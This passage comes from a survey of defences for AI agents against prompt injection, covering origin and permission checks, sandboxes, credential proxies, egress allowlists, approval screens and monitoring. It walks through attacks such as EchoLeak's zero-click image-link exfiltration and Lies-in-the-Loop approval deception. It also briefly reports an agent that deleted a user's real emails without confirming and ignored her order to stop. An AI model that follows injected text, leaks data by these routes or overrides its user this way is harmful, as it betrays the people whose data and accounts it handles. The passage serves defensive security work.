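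Checking the origin of arguments accounts for much of SARA's protection. Removing the veto on unsupported arguments raised the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 0.06% to 2.49% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 2.73% on AgentDyn. The additional attacks that succeeded stayed within the general task and the expected sequence of calls, and changed only a detail such as the recipient. Removing the record of earlier successful calls did not let more attacks through, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points because SARA no longer had a record to support identifiers the agent had looked up.

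SARA uses language models to write the contract, probe the results and review the calls, so it is partly a model-level defence. Its evaluation used four fixed styles of injection and no adaptive attacker. The low attack success rates therefore have the same weakness as the early results for the model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. SARA also roughly doubled the number of input tokens.

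### How much the tracking itself adds

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system with separate checks for origin and permission, and measured what each check contributes. Just before a tool call runs, PACE freezes it so that nothing can change it after the check, and matches each argument against the values the agent has already seen. It uses these matches to build a graph that links sources, such as a web page or a secret, to the call's effects.

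The path check looks for a route through the graph from an untrusted or secret source to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it proposes the least disruptive way to cut the route, usually by blocking the call. The permission check lists the call's effects and compares them with what the user's authenticated request allows, including the recipient, budget and expiry time.

Li and colleagues prove that their certified design keeps these routes cut, provided the graph captures them. All their experiments use a more permissive version, which can allow a call that fails the path check if it passes the permission check. The proof doesn't cover those calls. The table shows why they made that change, using results from a comparison on a subset of cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B.

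| Checks in use | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn ASR | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Permission check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full system as tested | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Used alone, the path check stopped every attack but also blocked nearly all legitimate work. After an agent has read some outside text, almost everything it does draws on that text in some way, so a strict rule about origins blocks most of its actions. In the AgentDyn runs, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. The permission check provided most of the usable security. A version without the path check but with PACE's rules for adapting blocked calls matched the full system on every attack measure except those from WASP, a web-browsing benchmark. Li and colleagues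 accept that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own.

This suggests that a hospital adding a monitor to an existing agent should get the permissions right first. Tracking origins could still be useful in a system like CaMeL, which keeps the sources apart from the start, whereas PACE infers origins by matching values after the model has mixed everything together.

Across all eight benchmarks, the tested version of PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. PACE cut the success rate of the most effective type of attack in AgentDojo from 48% to 0% on Qwen, from nearly 100% to 5.1% on a DeepSeek model, and from 100% to 8.1% on an OpenAI model. Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search against 30 targets. It succeeded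 on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE, although with so few targets the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. All 30 targets were outside what the user had authorised, so the search didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions.

Li and colleagues' figures for rival systems should be treated with caution. They report attack success rates of 28% and 36% for CaMeL on AgentDojo with two of their models, while CaMeL's rates were below 0.3% in the test of SARA. Li and colleagues counted only the most successful type of attack for each model, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Both teams ran CaMeL themselves as a competitor to their own system.

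### Labels that are wrong from the start

All of these systems need something to assign the first label, and most trust whatever the user types, including a hostile email pasted into the chat. The same problem affects sources that look internal. Dongol points out that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then break a task, which somebody would notice, instead of creating a vulnerability that goes unnoticed.

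Labels can also get lost inside the model. A monitor with access only to tool calls and results can't trace how the model turned a sentence in a letter into a tool-call argument. PACE recognises exact copies and some re-encodings of a protected value, but it misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system meant to carry labels through the model too. CaMeL and FIDES can avoid the problem by giving everything a model produces the most restrictive label of anything it read, which is safe but also marks harmless output as untrusted.

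### Side channels

A side channel discloses information through a system's behavior instead of through the data it sends. In one of Dongol's examples, a plan asks the quarantined model a question about an email and sends the attacker a public 1 or 0 depending on the answer. The labels follow data from one variable to the next but don't track the influence of a decision, so the label check passes either constant. If an injection makes the answer depend on Alice's private notes, the attacker learns something about the notes from which constant arrives.

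CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that the attacker triggers. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the decisions behind them. This should close the channel in Dongol's example, but Dongol hasn't yet modelled that mode. Refusals can also leak a secret if an attacker can see which calls the monitor refused, for instance in an error message, because an injection can request a call whose details depend on the secret.

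These channels carry little information. At one yes-or-no answer per run, an attacker would need about 34 successful runs to learn a ten-digit account number, which makes theft slower and easier to notice than a single message containing the number. The limit offers less protection when the secret is itself a yes or no, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis.

### Tasks that the text has to direct

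Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. An agent that sends today's schedule to a manager can make the same calls whatever is in the calendar. Working through a to-do list like the one in Progent's example is not data independent, because anyone who can add to the list can influence which tools the agent uses.

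Restricting the quarantined model's answers helps when there are only a few options. An assistant that sorts referrals can let the model answer only "urgent" or "routine". An instruction hidden in a referral could still move a patient up or down the queue, but could do nothing else. For more open-ended tasks, CaMeL and some similar systems ask the user to approve the action, which protects the user only if they notice that something is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues consider securing these tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

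### Harm that stays in the text

Labels record where text came from, not whether it is accurate, so even correct labels don't stop the hidden line from making the assistant leave a symptom out of its summary. For the same reason, in the program for the hospital's reply, the letter can change the wording of the message while the address stays correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from what their system tries to prevent. In medicine, such harm includes altered diagnoses.

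Labels can limit how far such text spreads. A policy can stop an untrusted summary from automatically entering the patient's record or serving as trusted input to another agent. But it can't show the clinician reading the summary which sentence is false.

### Use outside the laboratory

There is little evidence of production use. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES but don't name a product or say who uses it. Microsoft has published a tutorial with code. The other results come from benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested PACE only in benchmark sandboxes, without the features a live service would need to recover from a crash partway through a call.

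The effort of switching may be part of the reason. Narisetty and colleagues write that a developer has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, or adopt a new planner to use FIDES, while Progent can check an existing agent's tool calls. The simpler patterns need much less work. A hospital can use its existing software to lock the list of tool calls, or remove the message tool, before the assistant opens a letter.

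## Containing a compromised agent: sandboxes, credentials and network exits

Locking the list of tool calls protects less if one of the tools runs code. Suppose the hospital assistant can run short scripts to convert scanned letters into text. The hidden line in a referral letter causes the model to write a script that searches the computer for patient files and passwords and sends them to the attacker's server. The policy allows the tool call because running scripts is part of the assistant's job. The damage depends on what the script can reach.

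Containment assumes that some injections will get this far. Microsoft (2025) doesn't rely on blocking every injection in its own products, and tries to design them so that a successful one doesn't harm customers. A sandbox would separate the hospital's script from the rest of the computer, and a credential proxy would keep passwords and keys out of the script's reach. An egress allowlist, a list of the only network destinations a system may contact, would block the connection to the attacker's server.

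### Running the agent's code in a sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Servers often run programs in containers, which give each program its own view of the files and the network. But containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug through a system call may escape its container and take over the whole machine.

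gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a system call from the script is handled as follows:

1. The script asks to open a file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before it reaches the machine's kernel and gives it to the Sentry, a program that does a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary application.
3. The Sentry carries out the call with its own code. It never passes the script's call straight through.
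4. If the Sentry needs something from the machine, it makes one of a short list of system calls that gVisor permits it. For files, it asks a separate process that manages the container's own file system.

To take over the whole machine, an attacker has to find a flaw in the Sentry and then a flaw in the real kernel that the Sentry's few permitted calls can trigger. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

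A hijacked agent often doesn't need to break out of its sandbox, because the letters and records it works with are already inside. A program in the gVisor sandbox can still read and write the files in its container and make network connections. gVisor leaves network rules to other software and offers little defence against attacks on the hardware. Its developers write that a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture".

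The hospital therefore has to decide what goes into the container. It could start a new one for each task, holding only letter 5520 and a folder that is deleted afterwards. Anthropic's guide to deploying its coding agent securely warns that even a read-only folder of code can expose credentials, and suggests copying in only the files the agent needs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) pairs limits on files with limits on the network, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

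Intercepting every call takes time. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, the largest slowdowns are likely in programs that constantly read files or use the network, such as databases. For an agent, the delay is probably small compared with the wait for the model. Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. He puts the slowdown for reading files in sequence at 20–40%, but doesn't explain how he got either figure.

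The agent can instead run in a virtual machine, which has its own complete operating system. Firecracker can start a lightweight virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses fewer resources because it relies on restrictions built into the operating system and needs no containers, but the agent's programs share the machine's kernel.

### Keeping the keys away from the agent

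Many online services recognise a program by an API key or token, a secret string that the program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string can usually use it from anywhere until it expires or someone cancels it. In most production deployments the agent carries such tokens, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*. If the script finds one and sends it to the attacker, the attacker can use the service without the agent.

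With a credential proxy, the agent never holds the key:

1. The agent sends its request, without a key, to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
2. The proxy checks the request against its rules, for example on which services the agent may use and how often.
3. The proxy adds the key from its own store, forwards the request to the service and logs it.
4. The service replies to the proxy, which passes the reply to the agent.

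*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial version in which the agent's code names a service and the proxy supplies the key. Code inside the sandbox was able to use a GitHub account, but it found no key in its settings, in twelve places where programs usually store keys, or in the request it had prepared. The researchers also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back. All 16 security checks gave the expected result.

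The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they present the study as a small functional check. They didn't test what happens if an approved service redirects a request elsewhere or an attacker takes control of it. No key leaked, but one connection failed because the proxy put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the URL.

An attacker can no longer steal the key and use it later, but can still use the proxy while the agent is hijacked. If the key permits deleting records, the attacker can delete them through the proxy. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate several threats before and after adding the proxy, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The rating for an attacker finding a key on the agent's machine fell from 20 to 4, but the rating for keys with excessive rights fell only from 20 to 15, because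 hiding a key doesn't reduce what it can do.

The hospital should therefore give the proxy a read-only key for summaries and a separate key for saving drafts. Microsoft recommends granting agents privileges only when needed and removing them after each use. The proxy can also inspect each request and use the key only for the patient in the current task. It should refuse requests to create new keys, since the reply might contain one.

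Programs normally encrypt requests before sending them, so a credential proxy can't read them or add keys. Anthropic describes two solutions. A developer can build a tool that takes the agent's request and contacts the service from outside the sandbox, but may have to build one for each service. Or the proxy can decrypt all the agent's traffic, add keys and encrypt it again. This works with any web service, but the agent's software has to trust the proxy's security certificate, and somebody has to manage those certificates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so the network has to redirect or block their traffic.

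Storing all the keys in one place makes it a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, the company disclosed unauthorised access to secrets stored for its users' applications and advised those affected to replace their keys.

### Restricting where data can go

Without a network restriction, the script can send the referral letter to any server on the internet. An egress allowlist blocks this in the network:

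1. An administrator lists the destinations that each kind of agent needs.
2. The administrator removes every other route out of the sandbox, so that all traffic has to pass through a firewall or proxy.
3. When the agent opens a connection, the firewall or proxy compares the destination with the list.
4. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes through. Otherwise the firewall or proxy blocks it and records the attempt.

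In the strictest arrangement Anthropic describes, the container has no network connection, only a local channel to the proxy. Programs inside it cannot even look up a website's address. This blocks a less obvious leak, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up.

The agent can't send data to a server the attacker controls, which would be the simplest destination, or download malicious software from one. The attempt also leaves a record that may alert the hospital.

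Data can still leave through any service on the list. In Maiti's design, research and development agents may contact GitHub, and operations agents may contact Slack and Telegram. An attacker can open an account on any of these services and include its key in the injected text. The agent could then send data to that account without using the hospital's key. A proxy that discards keys supplied by the agent would prevent this, provided it can decrypt the traffic.

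Posting to the hospital's own account can also leak data if outsiders can read the channel. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) suggests a rule that forbids posting once the agent has read a confidential record, but the firewall can't enforce it without information about what the agent has read.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised the containment designs for its own products partly because of failures along permitted network routes.

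A program may also misstate its destination. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime checks the site name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code could use "domain fronting", which means naming an approved site but requesting a different one from a server that hosts both. Decrypting the traffic lets the proxy check the real request, but requires managing certificates.

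The list needs regular maintenance. Maiti notes that administrators have to update the rules, or use software that tracks the changes, because large online services often change their IP addresses. Developers also need temporary exceptions when they connect an agent to something new. The hospital assistant may need only a few destinations, but an agent that has to browse the open web can't work with such a short list.

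### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that information by sending one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

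Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published accounts:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email worded like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection didn't flag it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all in the model's input.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email and wrote an answer containing an image link, with confidential details inside the link's web address. A filter that normally removed outside links missed it, because the link was in a less common format.
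4. The employee's application tried to load the image automatically. Requesting an image sends its full web address, so the confidential details went with the request, and the employee didn't have to click anything.
5. The application could load images only from approved sites. The attacker's server wasn't approved, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received. It forwarded the request to the attacker.

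Data could leave Copilot through the software that displayed its answers. A review of Copilot's tools might have missed this, because Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. An allowlist limited the addresses that the display software could contact, but it included a service that would contact any other address on request. Approving a service therefore requires checking where it can forward data, as well as who runs it.

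An earlier flaw in Copilot let data out in a similar way. Researchers reported it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). The model hid data in a link that the user had to click, whereas EchoLeak used an image that loaded automatically, so the data leaked without a click.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that customers didn't have to do anything and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip this kind of link and embedded images from outside material, and reported options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. Excluding those messages makes Copilot somewhat less useful, since they may contain information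 an employee needs.

In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft describes how it responded to another image leak, reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It blocked that exit, then looked for variants and also blocked certain untrusted links. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Both companies' measures work even if the model follows the injected text.

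Reddy and Gujral likewise expect that strict limits on image loading would stop EchoLeak's automatic leak, but that labels on untrusted text would not. They ran no experiments, so their comparison of defences is theoretical.

Data sent out by a hosted agent may bypass the customer's own firewall. In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect information from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained that information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in monitoring on the customer's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. A hospital that rents a hosted assistant has to rely on the supplier to restrict outbound requests like this, and should ask for evidence that the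 supplier does.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti's *Caging the Agents* (March 2026) combines these mechanisms in a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The design has four layers: gVisor sandboxing, a credential proxy beside each agent, a separate egress allowlist for each kind of agent, and rules for which text the model should trust.

The paper's most useful evidence is an audit of the company's machines on 11 March. One agent's startup file, `.bashrc`, contained twelve API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for the cloud service that ran its model. Another agent's startup file contained a cloud key. On two machines, every program could read the agent's credentials file. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day, but less serious ones with credentials in scattered files remained open. Six of the nine machines had no significant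 findings.

These findings are a good reason to use a credential proxy, because keys had accumulated where a hijacked agent could find them. But they don't show that the proxy works, since the company's machines didn't yet have one. The abstract says the company deployed the four-layer architecture, but a later section calls the full design the "current migration target". The table shows how far the containment controls had progressed.

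| Control | 3 February | 16 February | 9 March | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | In startup files | In a file with restricted access | In a file with restricted access | Held by the proxy |
| Network exits | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Filtered name lookups and logged traffic | Allowlist for each agent |
| Isolation | None | None | Separate user accounts | gVisor |

The dates refer to standard machine setups, and the March audit shows that some machines did not match the latest one. Maiti describes the work as a 90-day record, but the dated steps span only 36 days. Ninety days from the first setup would end in May, after the paper's date.

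Maiti matched his layers to the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* and concluded that they directly address nine. One of the nine is a case of agents usefully helping each other, which needed no defence, so only eight are attacks. He based the matching on what the controls should do, without testing them against attacks or measuring an attack success rate. Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and calls the agents "our production fleet", so he is describing his own company's security.

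Maiti calls the rules about which text the model should trust the "most brittle" layer. If the model disobeys them, he expects the other three layers to limit the damage, because an attacker can't override their restrictions with natural language.

An AI agent named Tony carried out the audit, with remote access to all nine machines. In the target design, Tony's allowlist includes every machine and the cloud's metadata service, which can issue credentials to programs running in the cloud. Kenney and colleagues, by contrast, checked that their sandbox could not reach such services. Maiti recognises that Tony is the most valuable target in the fleet and keeps Tony's activity logs where the agent can't alter them. He also suggests replacing Tony with an ordinary scanning program, or separating the permission to scan from the permission to make repairs. An ordinary scanner would be safer, because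 it can search a file for keys without following instructions hidden in the file.

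## Human approval, transaction limits and monitoring

An agent with a narrow policy and limited outbound network access can still do harm through the actions it is allowed to take. The hospital assistant can save a note with a false dose, and a finance agent can pay a genuine invoice into the wrong account. An approval step lets a person stop such an action before it runs, while limits and monitoring reduce the damage from any attack that person misses.

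### Which actions should wait for a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A hospital therefore has to limit approval requests to actions that are hard to undo, move money, send data outside, or change a record that other people act on, and leave out routine ones such as opening a letter or saving a draft. The software should block any action that no task requires instead of asking for approval, because someone might carelessly approve what an attacker wants.

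Suppose a finance agent pays suppliers' invoices, and a hidden line in one invoice gives it a new bank account number. The payment system holds any payment that is above £5,000 or goes to a new account until a second person approves it from their own login. That person sees the amount, payee and account number, with a note that the account number came from the invoice and differs from the one in the supplier register. They then ring the supplier on the phone number in the register, because the attacker could have changed the one on the invoice too.

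A medication order needs a clinician's approval because somebody has to judge whether the dose is right. The assistant may draft the order, but only a clinician with prescribing rights can sign it, and the record system sends no unsigned order to the pharmacy. To catch a dose that a hidden line in letter 5520 has changed from 5 mg to 50 mg, the clinician needs to see the patient's name and number, the drug, the exact dose and how often to give it. The screen should also show the sentence in the letter that the dose came from, and the patient's allergies and current medicines. The record system has to supply these itself, because if the assistant supplied them, one injection could change the order and also hide the reason to refuse it.

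*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that participants in a 48-person study preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. A check at the end is also less useful against an attack, because earlier steps may already have taken effect.

### Who writes the approval request

Many coding agents write their own approval requests, so a hijacked agent can describe a dangerous action as a harmless one. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop that does this. The agent gives a misleading summary, or adds so much harmless text that the dangerous command scrolls out of view. It may also get approval for one action and then run another. The vendors who received the report considered the attack outside the threats they defend against.

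Weng sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

- A trusted component outside the agent describes the action, working from the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, even if the agent has disguised it.
- The agent can't draw over the approval screen or answer it.
- The approval covers that exact action and no other.

Software can meet the last condition by storing a hash of the approved action and refusing to run anything with a different hash. If the dose changes after the clinician signs, the order needs a new signature. Banks and makers of hardware wallets, which hold cryptocurrency keys, already use a similar arrangement in which the transaction details go to a trusted display, bypassing software that an attacker may control.

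The second condition is hardest to meet for an agent that runs commands. Weng built a prototype that analyses commands and tested it on 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. It let 10% through without a warning. It also marked 87% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, and each of these would need an approval prompt. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts but let more attacks through. A payment or a medication order is much easier to describe faithfully because it has only a few named fields. Weng assumed the protected screen and the interception of every action but did not build either.

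### Requests that look routine

Even an accurate description can mislead if it covers only the next step. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note makes the agent fill a file called `report.csv` with the raw invoice rows, and the agent then asks for approval to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name are all as expected, but the request doesn't describe the file's contents.

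Hossain and colleagues tested how much information reviewers need to see. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
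| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the steps that showed it. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either of the last two screens approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

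Half of the requests in this study were harmful, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work. They still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, even on the best screen.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone isn't proof of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users do refuse other kinds of request, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents.

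Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that fall may be due to differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. The testers were working in a test environment, with no project of their own at risk.

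At these rates, two approvers would still miss most dangerous requests. If each independently catches 13.6% of them, together they catch 25%. Two people who read the same misleading summary will probably do worse, so the second person in the payment example checks the account number against another source.

Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with a classifier that reviews each action. The classifier, a model-level defence, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison when it made the classifier the default, so the result needs independent confirmation.

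*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

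Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. When participants saw only a notice at the start, 8.6% of them spotted anything wrong. In one task, a tampered questionnaire skewed the diagnosis in a medical report. Participants rated this task the most dangerous of the nine, but spotted only 7.3% of the attacks.

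Only 24 of the 303 participants worked in healthcare, so the result is weak evidence of how clinicians would perform. But expertise may not protect them. Participants with advanced technical skills spotted 6.8% of attacks under the same notice, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Li and colleagues leave open whether the same is true in medicine.

An alert that interrupted the work raised the overall rate to 25.0%, and it helped most where the answer was easy to check. The rate rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. For a medication order, a link to the exact sentence in the letter may therefore help more than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. However, some participants who missed the attack said the alerts made them feel safer.

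### Fewer prompts, with more in them

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask users less often and show them more each time. The evidence is stronger for showing more than for asking less. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day with no outside attacker. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

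| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The day was too short to test the fatigue that sets in after 50 prompts.

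Reviewers still need to see fewer prompts, because making an informed decision takes time. They needed 33 seconds per prompt with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, so 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, and ten would take under six. A hospital can reduce the number of prompts by letting software decide the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks what each file was made from. When it also blocked violations and unclear cases, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs with one small model, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With a set of attacks designed to get around the monitor, harmful effects rose from 6 to 12.

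### Limits on amounts, speed and failures

A limit works even when the reviewer is tired. The payment system could cap each payment, but an attacker can split a large payment into small ones, so it also needs to cap the daily total for each payee and for the agent as a whole. For messages, the hospital could limit the assistant to sending five patient records an hour.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch harmful ones. The payment system can hold a transfer to a new account until the next day. The record system can keep every earlier version of a note and mark entries as deleted instead of erasing them. A wrong dose can't be undone once a patient has taken it, so the medication order still needs a signature beforehand.

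Limits on failed attempts hinder an attacker who has to try many versions of an injection. After Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. This suits a developer whose legitimate work has stalled, but during an injection it leaves the decision to a person who may be less likely to refuse than the classifier. The hospital assistant should instead end the session and send the letter to staff.

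The response to blocked calls should also be narrow. If three blocked calls shut down the assistant for everybody, an attacker could disable it with one letter. Setting aside letters from the same source does less harm.

### When the text is in many documents

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a leaflet that 50 practices attach to their referral letters, and the hospital receives 500 of these letters over a month. Each practice sends its usual number of letters, so none reaches a per-sender limit. The assistant starts a new session for each letter, so no session reaches a limit on failures. If the assistant follows the instruction in 0.2% of the letters, the attacker can expect one success. OWASP acknowledges that rate limits don't affect attacks that need only one try, and that attackers can get around the limits by working in parallel.

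A cap on outgoing records works better here if it counts all sessions together. With a total cap of five records an hour, 500 successful injections could leak only five records an hour between them, whereas a cap of five per session would let 500 sessions send 2,500. Neither cap would stop an attack in which each letter puts a false dose into its own patient's draft, because the assistant normally writes one draft per letter. A hospital's limits also wouldn't detect an attacker who sends one letter to each of a thousand hospitals.

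The repetition leaves a pattern. Blocked calls from many sessions may contain the same outside address or come after the same attachment. Staff can find that pattern only if the logs connect the sessions.

### Logging every tool call

A useful log records blocked calls as well as successful ones, and ties each to a user and a purpose. For the earlier attempt to open the wrong patient's record, an entry might read:

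```
time      2026-10-06 14:02:11
user      clinician 1042
purpose   draft a note from letter 5520
call      read_record, patient_id = 7732
decision  blocked: patient not in this task
approval  none requested
session   88213, call 4, after read_letter
```

The server fills in the user and the purpose, since a hijacked model could make up either. OWASP likewise warns that a model's stated reasoning is only more output, and recommends storing the log where the agent can't change it. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust* also recommends sending the user's identity with the call to the record system, so that the system can check the clinician's own rights.

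Such logs contain patient data, so OWASP suggests hiding or hashing some arguments. If an outside address is hashed, an investigator can still see that 40 sessions tried to reach it, but can't read the address from the hash.

### Detecting an attack in time

A single blocked call is weak evidence of an attack, because blocks can be common. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions. OWASP recommends watching for high rates of refusal, unusual sequences of actions, and sensitive operations soon after an agent has read outside content. A hospital could also plant a fictitious patient record that no task needs, so that any attempt to open it is suspicious.

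The time available depends on the limits. If an agent can release *r* records an hour and the hospital takes *t* hours to notice and stop it, the loss is at most

*r* × *t*

If an agent can send only five records an hour and staff take two hours to respond, an attacker gets ten records. An agent with no cap that sends one record a second would release 7,200 in the same time. An alert that nobody reads until Monday won't stop a leak on Friday night. Fogel, whose talk Infosecurity Magazine reported, says attacks can unfold in minutes or hours and that monitoring has to work at the agent's speed.

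OWASP recommends automatic containment for critical incidents and immediate human review for the next most serious. Containment can mean cancelling the agent's credentials, removing its tools or isolating its session, but it must not rely on the agent's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

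## How layers of control combine

By now the hospital has controls on incoming letters, on the assistant's tools and network connections, and on the actions that need a person's approval. A malicious letter has to get past all of them. Its chance of success depends on how often each control fails and on whether the same attacks get past several controls. It also matters whether the attacker has an easier way in.

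### Multiplying along one path

Suppose the inbox rules let through half of all malicious letters, and the model follows the hidden line in 30% of those it reads. The permission check and network rules let 20% of the resulting messages through, and the clinician who has to approve them misses 10%. One letter then succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003

or 0.3%. None of these illustrative layers is especially strong, yet together they stop 997 letters in 1,000.

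If an attacker sends a hundred such letters and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%. That estimate is probably too high if all the letters go to one hospital, since Anthropic's tests suggest that some targets keep resisting repeated attempts. It is more realistic if each letter goes to a different but similar hospital and the attacker needs only one success.

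By this arithmetic, adding a layer that misses 10% of attacks makes an attack ten times less likely to succeed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule, but adds that the multiplied probability needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

### When layers fail on the same attacks

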